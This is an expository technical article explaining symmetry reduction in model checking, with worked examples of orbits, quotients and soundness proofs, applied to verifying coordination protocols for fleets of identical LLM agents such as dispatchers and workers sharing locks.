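# Symmetry Reduction in Model Checking and the Verification of Fleets of Identical AI Agents

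## What does verifying a fleet of AI agents involve?

Model checking automatically checks whether a system can reach a situation that its designers want to rule out. An engineer writes a simplified description of the system, called the model, and a rule it should obey. A program called the model checker then examines every situation the model can reach. If the rule can be broken, the checker prints a sequence of steps that breaks it. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson, and separately Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis, started the field around 1980, and hardware designers have used it more than anyone else.

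Model checking is difficult because there can be so many situations to check. Systems with many identical parts have even more, but many of their situations differ only in which part is doing what. Symmetry reduction checks one situation from each group of such variants and skips the rest. *Symmetry in Temporal Logic Model Checking*, a 2006 survey by Miller, Donaldson and Calder, traces the technique to 1984, when researchers used it on Petri nets, a graphical notation for concurrent systems.

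Fleets of AI agents look like an obvious new use for symmetry reduction because they often consist of copies. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system in which a large language model selects and orders actions from a set of tools to reach a goal. An agent instance is one running copy of such a model together with its prompt, memory, tools and permissions, and a fleet is a set of agent instances that run at the same time and share resources or exchange messages. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents, all running Anthropic's model Claude, that wrote a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions. Each agent claimed a task by writing a text file into a common folder, and the version-control program git handled collisions (InfoQ, 2026).

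This kind of sharing easily goes wrong. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes an early design at Cursor, which makes coding tools, where agents with equal roles coordinated through a single file protected by a lock. Agents held the lock for too long, failed to release it, or tried to lock and unlock the file when they weren't allowed to. Twenty agents did about as much work as one to three, and more prompting didn't help.

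### A dispatcher and its workers

A small example shows most of the ideas. A dispatcher hands out jobs to n worker agents, all copies of one model. Every job ends with a deployment, in which the worker puts changed software onto a live server. Two deployments at once could leave the server with part of each, so a worker may deploy only while it holds a shared lock.

Each worker's local state, the part of the overall state that belongs to it alone, is idle, waiting or deploying. An idle worker starts waiting when the dispatcher gives it a job. If the lock is free, a waiting worker may take it and start deploying in a single step. A deploying worker finishes, releases the lock and goes back to idle. The rule to check is that no two workers deploy at once.

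The example is simple but realistic. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature in which a lead session assigns tasks to teammates, each a separate instance of Claude. Each task is pending, in progress or completed, and file locking prevents two teammates from claiming the same task.

### States, transitions and search

A state of the whole system describes what every worker is doing and who holds the lock at one moment. A transition is a single step from one state to another. All the states and transitions together form the state space, a graph with states as dots and transitions as arrows.

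The formal version is a Kripke structure, which Miller and colleagues write as M = (S, R, L, S₀). S is a finite set of states, and S₀ contains the states in which the system may start. R is a set of pairs (s, t), each meaning that t can follow s in one step, and every state must have at least one successor. L labels each state with the basic facts true in it, such as "worker 2 is deploying".

Checking the rule is then a graph search. The checker starts from the initial states, follows every arrow, and stores each state it reaches so it won't explore it twice. With three workers, all idle, there are three possible first steps, one for each worker that might get a job. The search continues until it finds a state with two workers deploying or runs out of new states. If it runs out, the rule holds in every state the model can reach, which testing could not establish.

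Suppose an engineer gets the lock slightly wrong, so that a worker reads the lock in one step and writes its own name into it in the next. (The model now needs a fourth local state, for a worker that has read the lock and not yet written to it.) The checker finds a run like this one:

1. The dispatcher gives worker 1 a job.
2. The dispatcher gives worker 2 a job.
3. Worker 1 reads the lock and finds it free.
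4. Worker 2 reads the lock and finds it free.
5. Worker 1 writes its name and deploys.
6. Worker 2 writes its name and deploys.

This is a counterexample, a concrete run that ends in a bad state. Ordinary testing could miss it for months, since it happens only when the second read comes in the short gap between the first read and the first write. The search cannot miss this run because it covers every order of events. A person still has to interpret the result because, as Miller and colleagues point out, a failed check means either that the system has a bug or that the model misdescribes the system.

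"No two workers deploy at once" is a safety property, a claim that no reachable state is bad. A finite run is enough to refute it. A liveness property is a claim that something good eventually happens, for example that every waiting worker gets to deploy. To refute that, the checker has to find an infinite run in which a worker's turn never comes, because after any finite run the turn might still come later. In a finite graph, this means finding a loop that the system can repeat forever. One standard method runs a second search from inside the first, looking for a path back to the state where the second search started.

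Lin's agents failed in both ways. Taking a lock illegally is a safety problem, while never releasing it is a liveness problem because the other agents wait forever. But a safety check can also look for some cases of waiting forever, since a deadlock, where no agent can take any step, is a state.

Work on language-model agents has tended to focus on safety properties. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a language model writes a coordination protocol and then repairs it using the model checker's counterexamples. The system checks for deadlock and for two agents holding the same lock, but it leaves out liveness by design. Its protocols contain loops that may legitimately never end, such as a reviewer that keeps rejecting drafts, so requiring termination would rule out correct designs.

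### State explosion

Each worker in the example has three local states, so n workers have 3^n combinations of states. Five workers have 243 combinations, and twenty have 3,486,784,401. Each added worker triples the number, and this exponential growth is called the state explosion problem.

With a correct lock, at most one worker deploys at a time, so the search never reaches most of these combinations. It reaches 2ⁿ + n·2ⁿ⁻¹ states, where the first term counts the states with no worker deploying and the second counts those with exactly one. That gives 112 states for five workers and 11,534,336 for twenty. The second figure is manageable, but the number of states more than doubles with each added worker, and three local states are a very crude model of an agent. With ten local states each, twenty workers have 10²⁰ combinations.

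In a task where agents share a codebase, Xia and colleagues counted 525 states with three agents and three locks, about 33,000 with five of each, and 2.1 million with seven of each. Dantas and colleagues explain that the time needed to check a single agent's model grows polynomially with the model's size, but that checking several agents running side by side is PSPACE-complete in the size of the components. No known method for PSPACE-complete problems avoids exponential time in the worst case. Symmetry reduction doesn't change that, but it helps when a system is more regular than the worst case.

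Designers of agent systems already appeal to symmetry informally. *Token Coherence* (2026) adapts a protocol from computer caches to agents that share documents. Its author checked the design with three agents, which took about 2,400 states, and believes it would also hold with ten "by the structural symmetry of the specification", but adds that this is unverified. The caution is right because symmetry among ten agents does not by itself carry a result over from three, since a fault might need four agents to appear. Symmetry can still shrink the ten-agent search, perhaps enough to make it practical to run.

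### What an agent instance consists of

Whether agents are interchangeable depends on their components. Copies of one model have identical weights, the numbers that training fixed in the neural network. Each agent also has a system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any work begins, and a context, the text the model is currently working from (instructions, messages, results of earlier actions). Agents often have a memory that lasts from one session to the next. An agent also has tools it can call, permissions that limit what it may do with them, and a name.

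The last ingredient is sampling. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two instances with the same weights and context can therefore give different answers.

Commercial tools set most of these parts separately. In the coding tool Claude Code, Anthropic lets users define a "subagent" in a file. The file must contain a name and a description, and can also set the model, tools, permissions, memory and level of effort. Each subagent works in its own context window. Anthropic recommends writing such a file for anyone who keeps starting "the same kind of worker with the same instructions". The file then acts as a template for several copies of an agent. Ten workers from one template start out nearly alike, and become less alike as their contexts fill with different work.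 They may also have access to their own identities. In Claude Code's agent teams, a file lists every member's name and identifier, and teammates can read it.

The model that a checker searches mainly describes how the agents coordinate. It doesn't list the states of a network with billions of weights, or all the texts that could fill its context. In the protocols of Xia and colleagues, a state records how far each agent has got in its instructions, which messages are in which queue, and who holds each lock. When an agent has to make a decision, the model lists the options and the checker follows all of them.

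AgentVerify, another tool, works similarly. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes it as treating the language model as a "non-deterministic oracle", which may return any permitted answer, inside a finite-state machine defined by the software that coordinates the agents. Dantas and colleagues describe richer models, whose states also include an agent's memory and its history of tool calls, with labels for facts such as whether the agent has logged in or overspent its budget. Each addition multiplies the number of states.

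So a successful check proves only a narrow claim. In the example, a worker that deploys terrible code while properly holding the lock breaks no rule. The proof also doesn't cover a worker that finds a way to deploy without asking for the lock, unless the server refuses such attempts. It does cover every order of events and every listed choice, which are what testing covers worst.

### Permutations, groups and automorphisms

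Permutations let us state precisely that agents are interchangeable. Suppose three workers are numbered 1, 2 and 3. A permutation reassigns these numbers so that no two workers share one. There are six permutations. The identity leaves every number unchanged, three others swap two workers and leave the third alone, and the remaining two rotate all three, for instance 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1.

A set of permutations is a group if doing any two of them in turn gives a permutation in the set, and each one can be undone by a permutation in the set. A group always includes the identity. All six permutations of three workers form a group, and so do the identity and the swap of 1 and 2. The identity, the swap of 1 and 2, and the swap of 2 and 3 do not form a group, because one swap followed by the other produces a rotation, which isn't in the set. For n workers, the full group has n! members (n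 × (n − 1) × … × 1), which is 120 for five workers and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty.

An automorphism is a relabelling that maps a graph onto itself, so that every arrow lands on an arrow. We can draw the three workers as dots, with an arrow from one to another if the first can send messages to the second. If every worker can write to every other, all six permutations are automorphisms. If the workers form a one-way ring, where 1 writes to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, only the three rotations, including the identity, are automorphisms. Swapping 1 and 2, for example, would turn the arrow from 1 to 2 into an arrow from 2 to 1, which doesn't exist. If 1 and 2 both report to 3 and there are no other arrows, the only automorphisms are the identity and the swap of 1 and 2. A symmetry group is a set of automorphisms that forms a group.

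The state space is also a graph, so the same definition applies. Take the state in which worker 1 is deploying, worker 2 is waiting and worker 3 is idle. Swapping workers 1 and 2 gives the state in which worker 2 is deploying and worker 1 is waiting. The swap must also change the lock from "held by 1" to "held by 2", or a waiting worker would hold the lock. If the swap turns every possible step of the system into a possible step, it is an automorphism of the state space.

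Two states belong to the same orbit if an element of the symmetry group turns one into the other. With all six permutations of the three workers allowed, the three states in which one worker deploys and the other two are idle form a single orbit. Merging each orbit into one state gives a smaller state space, called the quotient. If one state in an orbit has two workers deploying at once, all the states in that orbit do, so checking more than one seems wasteful.

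The remaining questions are when a checker can ignore which worker is which without missing a violation, and whether copies of a language model that share weights but have their own contexts, memories and names are interchangeable in the sense the mathematics requires.

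## Why is one state from each set of interchangeable states enough?

A checker can safely check only one state from each orbit if and only if the skipped states would reveal nothing new. Proving that they wouldn't requires one condition on the system and another on the property, and a checker that ignores either condition can approve a faulty design.

### Renaming the agents in a state

A permutation is applied to a state by replacing each agent's number with its new number everywhere in the state. *Symmetry and Model Checking* (Emerson and Sistla, 1996) gives an example with three processes, whose state is (N₁, T₂, C₃, turn = 1). Each letter is a local state, its subscript is the number of the process in that local state, and turn is a shared variable that holds a process number. Swapping 1 and 2 produces (N₂, T₁, C₃, turn = 2). The value of turn has changed, but it still refers to the process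 in local state N.

We write a state of the dispatcher's n workers as (g; ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ), where g is the value of the lock and ℓᵢ is the local state of worker i. A permutation π gives worker π(i) the local state that worker i had and changes the lock's value to π(g). A free lock stays free. For example, if worker 1 holds the lock, the rotation that sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1 gives worker 2 both the lock and worker 1's local state.

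The lock is an id-sensitive variable, meaning its value is the identity of an agent. If the engineer had modelled it as a switch with the values "free" and "taken", permuting the agents would not change it. *Better Verification Through Symmetry* (Ip and Dill, 1993) describes the same issue in hardware. Several processors keep copies of data from a shared memory, and a directory in the memory lists which processors have a copy. Swapping two processors means changing the directory too, or it will list a processor that has no copy.

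Names can also occur inside an agent's local state, and a swap must change them too. Suppose worker 1's notes contain the line "hand over to worker 2". After workers 1 and 2 are swapped, worker 2 has the notes, and the line must read "hand over to worker 1". If the swap left the line unchanged, worker 2 would be about to hand over to itself, which is a different situation from the original.

A permutation π is an automorphism of the state space only if, whenever the system can step from s to t, it can also step from π(s) to π(t). When the lock is free and workers 1 and 2 are both waiting, worker 1 may take the lock. Swapping the two workers turns this into a step in which worker 2 takes the lock, which the rules also permit. If the lock always went to the waiting worker with the lowest number, the swapped step would not exist, and the swap would not be an automorphism. Engineers usually show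 that a permutation is an automorphism by examining the system's description, without building the state space.

### Building the quotient

Each state belongs to exactly one orbit because the permutations form a group. The identity maps every state to itself, so every state belongs to an orbit. The group contains inverses, so if a permutation maps s to t, another maps t back to s. It also contains compositions, so if one permutation maps s to t and another maps t to u, a single permutation maps s to u.

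The quotient has an arrow from orbit A to orbit B if some state in A can step to some state in B. Its initial states are the orbits that contain an initial state of the system.

A checker stores one state from each orbit, called the representative. It takes a representative, computes its successors by the system's ordinary rules, replaces each successor with the representative of its orbit, and stores the result if it is new. The checker therefore never has to build the full state space. TLC, the checker for the specification language TLA+, works this way. Loncaric's *Practical TLA+ for Concurrent and Distributed Systems* shows two states that differ only by a swap of the names "Alice" and "Bob", which TLC converts to a single canonical state. Vanlightly's *An introduction to symmetry in TLA+* (2024) gives an example with two interchangeable counters, where merging reduces nine states to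 six.

A common choice of representative is the state whose local states are in sorted order. Sorting may leave more than one state when the model has id-sensitive variables, which hold component numbers. Appold (2010), in *Efficient Symmetry Reduction and the Use of State Symmetries*, gives the example of (A, B, B, 2) and (A, B, B, 3), where the last entry is such a variable. Swapping components 2 and 3 turns one state into the other, but sorting alone would keep both because their local states are in order. Appold therefore adds a rule that chooses the state with the larger number.

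Miller and colleagues work through an example small enough to write out in full. Two processes share a token. Each is neutral (N), trying (T) or critical (C), and a trying process may become critical only if it has the token. When it leaves the critical state it becomes neutral, and the token goes to either process at random. At the start both are neutral and either may have the token. Write CT1 for the state in which process 1 is critical, process 2 is trying and process 1 has the token. The system can reach twelve states, and swapping the processes pairs them off:

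| State kept | Swapped partner | Next states, after merging |
|---|---|---|
| NN1 | NN2 | TN1, NT1 |
| TN1 | NT2 | CN1, TT1 |
| NT1 | TN2 | TT1 |
| TT1 | TT2 | CT1 |
| CN1 | NC2 | NN1, CT1 |
| CT1 | TC2 | NT1, TN1 |

The last row shows how two states are merged. When process 1 leaves the critical state and the token goes to process 2, the system enters NT2. NT2 isn't in the table, so the arrow goes to its partner, TN1. No row has two processes critical at once, but we still need to know whether this proves anything about the twelve-state system.

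### The theorem and its proof for safety properties

There is reason to doubt that one state from each orbit is enough, because an arrow in the quotient requires only that *some* state in one orbit has a step to *some* state in the next. A path through three orbits might therefore combine a step from a to b with a step to c from b′, a different state in the same orbit as b. The system might have no run that contains both steps, so the quotient might have paths that match no real run.

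Clarke, Enders, Filkorn and Jha, and independently Emerson and Sistla, proved that this does no harm. Their theorem covers CTL*, a logic for properties of runs. Its formulas combine basic facts about states with operators such as "next", "until", "always" and "eventually", and with the phrases "on every path" and "on some path". Let G be a group of automorphisms of the state space M, let M_G be the quotient, and let [s] be the orbit of s. If the formula f is permutation-invariant, then

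M, s ⊨ f if and only if M_G, [s] ⊨ f,

where ⊨ means "satisfies". Miller and colleagues define permutation-invariance through the parts of f that contain no temporal operators. Take each such part at its largest. It must be true in s exactly when it is true in π(s), for every state s and every π in G. In a safety property the only such part is the description of a bad state, so the condition is that renaming agents never makes a bad state good or a good state bad.

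Emerson and Sistla prove the safety case separately in the conference version of *Symmetry and Model Checking*. They show that the system can reach a bad state from s₀ if and only if the quotient has a path from [s₀] to an orbit of bad states.

The easy direction is to show that every violation in the full system also appears in the quotient. If a run s₀ → s₁ → … → sₖ ends in a bad state, replacing each state with its orbit gives a run of the quotient, because each step becomes an arrow of the quotient by definition. The last orbit in this run contains a bad state.

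The other direction starts from a path of orbits O₀ → O₁ → … → Oₖ, where O₀ is the orbit of s₀ and the states in Oₖ are bad. It builds a real run one step at a time:

1. Because there is an arrow from O₀ to O₁, some state a in O₀ has a step to some state b in O₁.
2. The states a and s₀ are in the same orbit, so G contains a permutation π with π(a) = s₀.
3. Since π is an automorphism, it turns the step a → b into another real step, π(a) → π(b). This step starts at s₀.
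4. Call its end point s₁. It is a renamed version of b, so it lies in O₁.
5. Repeat the argument from s₁ with the arrow from O₁ to O₂, and continue until the run reaches some state sₖ in Oₖ.

Every state in Oₖ is bad, because the property is permutation-invariant and the orbit contains a bad state. So sₖ is bad, and the system can reach it.

Step 3 of the proof resolves the doubt about mismatched steps. If the quotient joins a step into b with a step out of b′, a permutation turns the second step into one that leaves b. With an asymmetric rule, such as a lock that favours low numbers, that step might not exist, and the proof would fail.

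The proof of the general theorem works the same way. At every step, the lifted run and the quotient path are in the same orbit, so the invariant parts of the formula have the same truth values along both. Formulas that combine these parts with "always", "until" and the other temporal operators therefore agree too. Every path in one model has a matching path in the other, so statements about "every path" or "some path" also have the same truth values in both models. Computer scientists call such a step-by-step match a bisimulation. Emerson and Sistla extend the result to the mu-calculus, another powerful logic of programs.

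The six-row table is therefore enough for the two processes with a token. The property "never two critical at once" is permutation-invariant and holds in all six rows, so it holds in all twelve states.

The dispatcher with three workers and a correct lock has twenty reachable states. Under all six permutations, two states are in the same orbit exactly when they have the same numbers of idle, waiting and deploying workers. This gives seven orbits, four with nobody deploying and three with one worker deploying, so none has two workers deploying. The state with all three workers idle is alone in its orbit, while the orbit with one worker in each local state has six members.

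With the faulty lock, which a worker reads in one step and writes in the next, the quotient contains a path to a bad orbit. Two workers start waiting, one after the other. They then read the lock in turn, and then deploy in turn. The full state space contains six such runs, depending on which of the three workers goes first and which goes second. The reduced search finds one path that represents all six.

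### Properties that name an agent

In the left column of the table, the second letter of each state represents process 2, and it is never C. The quotient therefore satisfies "process 2 is never critical", as Miller and colleagues point out. The claim is false because process 2 is critical in the reachable state NC2, but the table happens to keep that state's partner, CN1. If the table had kept the states in which process 2 has the token, the quotient would have satisfied the equally false claim that process 1 is never critical.

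The property is not permutation-invariant, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. This is easy to get wrong because the checker runs normally and reports success. *Symmetry and Liveness* (Lamport, 2015) explains that when TLC reports that an invariant fails, the run it prints is a genuine counterexample. But if the specification or the invariant is not symmetric, TLC may miss an error.

An engineer who writes a property about one agent often means it to apply to all of them. "Worker 2 never deploys without the lock" is usually an instance of "no worker ever deploys without the lock", which is stronger and permutation-invariant. Ip and Dill added a data type for interchangeable processors to the input language of their checker, Murφ. The type has no constants, so an engineer can write "for every processor" but not "processor 2".

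When the property is about one particular agent, the checker can keep only the permutations that fix that agent's number. These still form a group, and the property is invariant under it, so the theorem applies again, though the quotient is larger. For three workers and a property about worker 2, only the identity and the swap of 1 and 3 remain, and the twenty states form thirteen orbits instead of seven. With the two token-sharing processes, only the identity remains, so no states merge. A property that relates two named agents requires permutations that fix both.

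Testing whether a permutation leaves a property unchanged can be difficult. Emerson and Sistla prove that the problem is co-NP-complete even for formulas without temporal operators, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. They add that in practice one can often tell by inspection, because most properties are short or have an obvious form such as "for all i".

The other solution is to keep the full group and record how the merging renumbers the agents. In an annotated quotient, each arrow carries a permutation. An arrow labeled π from representative r to representative r′ means that the real step goes from r to π(r′). The checker can then follow one agent as its number changes. If the agent has number j before the arrow, it has number π⁻¹(j) after it, where π⁻¹ undoes π.

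Here is a path through the six-row table with its labels:

| State stored | Label on the arrow into it | Number of the real process 2 | Real state |
|---|---|---|---|
| NN1 | (start) | 2 | NN1 |
| TN1 | identity | 2 | TN1 |
| CN1 | identity | 2 | CN1 |
| CT1 | identity | 2 | CT1 |
| TN1 | swap | 1 | NT2 |
| CN1 | identity | 1 | NC2 |

The stored states never have a C in second place. But after the swap, process 2 is tracked in first place, and it is critical in the last row. The annotated quotient therefore correctly refutes "process 2 is never critical".

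Following an agent also lets one quotient serve for many properties, but it enlarges the search. In Emerson and Sistla's method, the checker explores combinations of a representative, an agent's number and a state of a small automaton that monitors the property. There can be as many combinations as the number of representatives times the number of agents times the number of automaton states. *Symmetry and Reduced Symmetry In Model Checking* (2004) also develops "guarded" quotients for systems that are not fully symmetric.

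### Turning a counterexample back into a run

The middle of that path also shows why a list of representatives makes a poor error report. In one step, process 1 appears to go from critical directly to trying, and process 2 from trying back to neutral. Neither transition is possible, so an engineer who mistook the list for an actual run would look for a bug in the wrong place.

The labels can be used to turn the reported path into a real run. Suppose the path visits representatives r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, with labels π₁, π₂ and so on. The real run starts at r₀, and its i-th state is π₁π₂…πᵢ(rᵢ), which means applying πᵢ to rᵢ first, then πᵢ₋₁, and so on back to π₁. In the table, only one label is a swap, so the last two states each need one swap. TN1 becomes NT2 and CN1 becomes NC2. In the real run, process 1 leaves the critical state, the token goes to process 2, and process 2 becomes critical.

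A checker that has stored no labels can still recover a run. It begins at the real starting state, computes its actual successors, picks one whose representative is the next state on the list, and repeats from there. The lifting proof shows that such a successor always exists.

### Why individual progress needs more care

The theorem directly covers the claim that whenever some worker in a fleet is waiting, some worker eventually deploys, because "some worker is waiting" and "some worker is deploying" are both permutation-invariant. It does not directly cover the claim that every waiting worker eventually deploys.

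Renaming the workers also leaves the claim about every worker unchanged, apart from the order of its n conditions. But each condition uses a temporal operator to link "worker i is waiting" to "worker i is deploying". The worker that deploys must be the one that waited, and an ordinary quotient doesn't record which worker that was. Only the identity permutation preserves all of these parts, so Emerson and Sistla conclude that the theorem allows no reduction if the checker treats the claim as a single formula.

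The six-row table also gives the wrong answer for the claim that process 1, once trying, eventually becomes critical. The claim seems to hold in the table because every path from TN1 or TT1 soon reaches CN1 or CT1. In the real system, process 2 can keep the token each time it finishes, so the states TN2, TT2 and TC2 can repeat forever while process 1 keeps trying.

The quotient can also give false alarms. Suppose the token always goes to the other process after use. The quotient then has a loop through CT1, TN1 and TT1, in which process 2 appears never to become critical. But one trip around this loop corresponds to only half of the real six-step loop, in which each process becomes critical once.

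The engineer can check the claim soundly by splitting it into n promises, one per worker, and checking each in a quotient whose permutations fix that worker. If the starting state is fully symmetric, for example with every worker idle and the lock free, Emerson and Sistla show that checking one promise is enough, because renaming would turn any failure for worker 5 into a failure for worker 1 from the same starting state. An annotated quotient also works, because its labels keep track of who was waiting.

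Fairness assumptions add another difficulty. A worker may fail to deploy only because the modelled scheduler never lets it act, so engineers usually exclude such runs by assuming that every worker gets its turn, and these assumptions refer to each worker individually. Emerson and Sistla (1994) report that the original theorem covers formulas that express fairness but gives no savings under the standard assumptions.

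Loops also cause problems in the software. Suppose two waiting workers pass the lock back and forth without ever deploying. The two states belong to one orbit, so the system appears to stand still in the quotient. In *Specifying Liveness in TLA+*, Sergey warns that a checker can therefore miss an unproductive loop between equivalent states and approve a specification that violates its liveness property. Searches for deadlock need care for the same reason. Ip and Dill count a state as a deadlock if its only successor is itself, but they compare the two before replacing the successor with its representative. Otherwise, passing the lock back and forth would look like a deadlock.

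TLC's documentation advises against combining symmetry reduction with liveness checking. The passage quoted by Jay P. in *Temporal prop is violated, but error-trace doesn't show it* warns that symmetry can make TLC miss liveness errors or report nonexistent ones. This limitation comes from how TLC stores its graph of reachable states and doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers symmetric liveness properties as well as safety. According to Lamport, TLC may miss a liveness error even when the specification and the property are both symmetric, and correcting this would require it to record more information while building the graph. Checking invariants doesn't have this problem, so checks limited to safety and deadlock, like those of TraceFix, are the easiest to combine with symmetry reduction.

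### Does the starting state have to be symmetric?

Fleets rarely start with every agent in the same condition, so it matters whether the method requires this. Several published definitions suggest that it does. Ip and Dill require an automorphism to map starting states to starting states, as does Appold, and Lamport counts a specification as symmetric only if its initial condition is symmetric. If the structure has a starting state, Emerson and Sistla require an automorphism to leave it unchanged. Miller and colleagues define the quotient without any such requirement.

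The proof doesn't require the starting state to be symmetric. Lifting begins at the actual starting state s₀ and never renames it. It uses the symmetry of the steps and of the bad states. The theorem holds separately for every state s, and Appold also states it in that form, despite the stricter definition.

Suppose worker 1 starts with a deployment credential, no step can pass the credential on, and only a waiting worker with the credential may take the lock. The same rules apply to every worker, so all six permutations of three workers are still automorphisms, provided the state space includes the states in which worker 2 or 3 has the credential. Although the starting state is not symmetric, a checker that uses all six permutations still gets the right answer about whether two workers can deploy at once.

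The reduction is smaller, however. The system can now reach twelve states, since worker 1 has three possible local states and the others have two each. Worker 1 has the credential in all twelve, so only a permutation that fixes worker 1 can map one of these states to another. The twelve states therefore form nine orbits, as many as if the checker had used only the swap of workers 2 and 3.

Careful authors include the condition on s₀ partly because of how they define the state space. If it contains only the states reachable from s₀, swapping workers 1 and 2 leads outside it, to states in which worker 2 has the credential, so the swap isn't an automorphism of that smaller graph. The condition rules out such permutations. Some definitions also include "this is a starting state" among the basic facts in a state's label, which an automorphism has to preserve. That matters for a property such as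 "the system can always return to its starting state", which is not permutation-invariant if the start is asymmetric.

When the set of starting states is symmetric, the representative of a starting state is also a starting state, so every state the checker stores is one the system can reach. Without this symmetry, the checker might begin from a representative in which worker 3 has the credential, even if the system cannot start that way. Its verdict on an invariant property would still be correct, but any counterexample would need one more renaming before it described a possible run.

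The starting state needs to be symmetric only when the engineer checks one agent and draws a conclusion about all of them. If worker 1 starts with the credential, "worker 2 never deploys" is true but "no worker ever deploys" is false. Emerson and Sistla's general rule is to group the agents that automorphisms can exchange without changing the starting state, then check one agent from each group. Here that means checking worker 1 and either of the other two.

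## When does a network's symmetry carry over to the system's behaviour?

A checker needs the symmetry group before it starts searching. In principle, an engineer could build the full state space and run a program that finds its automorphisms. But Miller and colleagues point out that nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding a graph's automorphisms, and that state spaces are enormous graphs. They also note that anyone with enough memory to build the full state space can search it directly, so the reduction would come too late to help.

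The symmetries therefore have to come from something much smaller, and the natural candidate is a graph of which agents communicate with which. For a dispatcher and twelve workers, this graph has 13 nodes and its symmetries are easy to see, but they are not always symmetries of the system's behaviour.

### From the communication graph to the state space

Emerson and Sistla define the communication relation, CR, as a graph with a node for each process and an edge between any two processes that share a variable. They assume that exactly two processes share each variable. If all the processes are isomorphic and normal, every automorphism of CR is also an automorphism of the state space M. In symbols, Aut CR ≤ Aut M, where ≤ means "is a subgroup of".

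Processes are isomorphic if they have the same rules apart from their own numbers. If process 3 has a rule for moving from waiting to deploying, process 5 has the same rule with 5 in place of 3. A process is normal if it treats all its neighbours alike, meaning that each rule's condition applies the same test to every neighbour and its action makes the same change to the variables shared with each of them. A normal process can have the rule "move if no neighbour is deploying" but not "move if my left neighbour isn't deploying".

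The proof has two steps:

1. Take an automorphism π of the graph and rewrite the program, replacing each process number j with π(j). Because π preserves the lines of the graph, it turns the neighbours of process i into the neighbours of process π(i). Because the processes are isomorphic and normal, the rewritten rules of process i are the rules that process π(i) already had. The program as a whole has not changed.
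2. Suppose some rule takes the system from state s to state t. The renamed rule takes it from π(s) to π(t), and step 1 showed that the program contains the renamed rule. So π is an automorphism of the state space.

The second step doesn't depend on the graph. Any renaming that leaves the meaning of the program unchanged is an automorphism of the state space, whether or not the processes are normal. This more general version is needed for the dispatcher, because each of its rules gives a job to one worker and so doesn't treat all its neighbours alike. The dispatcher has such a rule for every worker, so renaming the workers only reorders the rules.

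### Shared locks and message channels

The lock in the dispatcher example doesn't fit Emerson and Sistla's graph because all the workers share the lock. According to Miller and colleagues, Clarke, Emerson, Jha and Sistla generalised the graph to a coloured hypergraph in 1998. A hyperedge can join any number of dots, so one hyperedge joining all the workers represents the lock. Two dots have the same colour exactly when their processes are isomorphic, and an automorphism must preserve colours as well as hyperedges. Every automorphism of the hypergraph is then an automorphism of the state space. The dispatcher has its own colour, so no automorphism swaps it with a worker.

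Many agents communicate by messages instead of shared variables. *Finding Symmetry in Models of Concurrent Systems by Static Channel Diagram Analysis* (Donaldson, Miller and Calder, 2005) covers this case. Its static channel diagram has a dot for each process and each message channel. An arrow runs from a process to a channel if the process's program contains an instruction to send on that channel, and from the channel to the process if the program contains an instruction to receive from it. Colours mark the types of processes and channels. A tool can draw the diagram in time proportional to the length of the program.

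The diagram is "static" because it is drawn from the program text alone. It omits channels whose names a process gets at run time, and it includes sends that never happen. Donaldson and colleagues prove that the diagram's automorphisms carry over to the state space, provided that renaming turns every statement of the program into another statement of the program and that the variables have symmetric initial values.

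*Automatic Symmetry Detection for Model Checking Using Computational Group Theory* (Donaldson and Miller, 2005) applies the method to an email system that resembles a dispatcher with workers. Five clients put messages into one network channel, and a mailer forwards each message to the recipient's mailbox. Swapping clients 1 and 2 is an automorphism only if you also swap their mailboxes. The diagram has 5! = 120 automorphisms, one for each way of permuting the clients along with their mailboxes.

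Such links between components are easy to overlook. In Vanlightly's example, two nodes each own one counter. Declaring only the nodes or only the counters interchangeable leaves all 25 states, while declaring both interchangeable reduces them to 15. An agent instance has the same kind of link to its own working folder or message queue.

### Symmetry groups of common fleets

We can now count the permutations for some likely fleets, assuming that agents with the same role run the same program.

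| Layout | Permutations |
|---|---|
| Dispatcher with 12 workers | 12! = 479,001,600 |
| Dispatcher with 8 coders and 4 reviewers | 8! × 4! = 967,680 |
| Three sub-dispatchers with 4 workers each | (4!)³ × 3! = 82,944 |
| Ring of 12 agents, two-way | 24 |
| Ring of 12 agents, one-way | 12 |
| Pipeline of 12 agents, one-way | 1 |

With three sub-dispatchers, the four workers in each team can change places in 24 ways, which gives 24³ = 13,824 combinations. Whole teams can also change places, in six ways, for a total of 82,944 permutations. But a worker can't move to another team on its own, because it would then report to a different sub-dispatcher. Twelve workers under a single dispatcher don't have this restriction, so they have 5,775 times as many permutations.

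Emerson and Sistla count 2n automorphisms for a ring of n processes because they include reflections, which exchange left and right. A one-way ring has only the n rotations. A pipeline has no symmetry, even if all twelve agents are identical, because it has a first and a last agent.

### Why a symmetric network is not enough

Donaldson and Miller's mailer contains a line that sets the number of a blocked client to 3, and the mailer discards every message from that client. Swapping clients 2 and 3 turns the line into one that blocks client 2, which the program does not contain. Of the 120 permutations of the clients, only the 24 that leave client 3 in place remain symmetries of the program, even though the line does not change the network diagram.

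In the dining philosophers problem, which Dijkstra posed in 1965, five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat and can pick up only one at a time. If every philosopher picks up the left fork first, all five can end up holding one fork and waiting forever for the other. This protocol is flawed but symmetric, because every rotation of the table turns possible steps into possible steps.

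A standard fix is to number the forks and require each philosopher to pick up the lower-numbered one first. Any fork a waiting philosopher holds then has a lower number than the one they want. The numbers increase along a chain of waiting philosophers, so the chain can't form a circle. The protocol that TraceFix generated for this problem also orders the forks.

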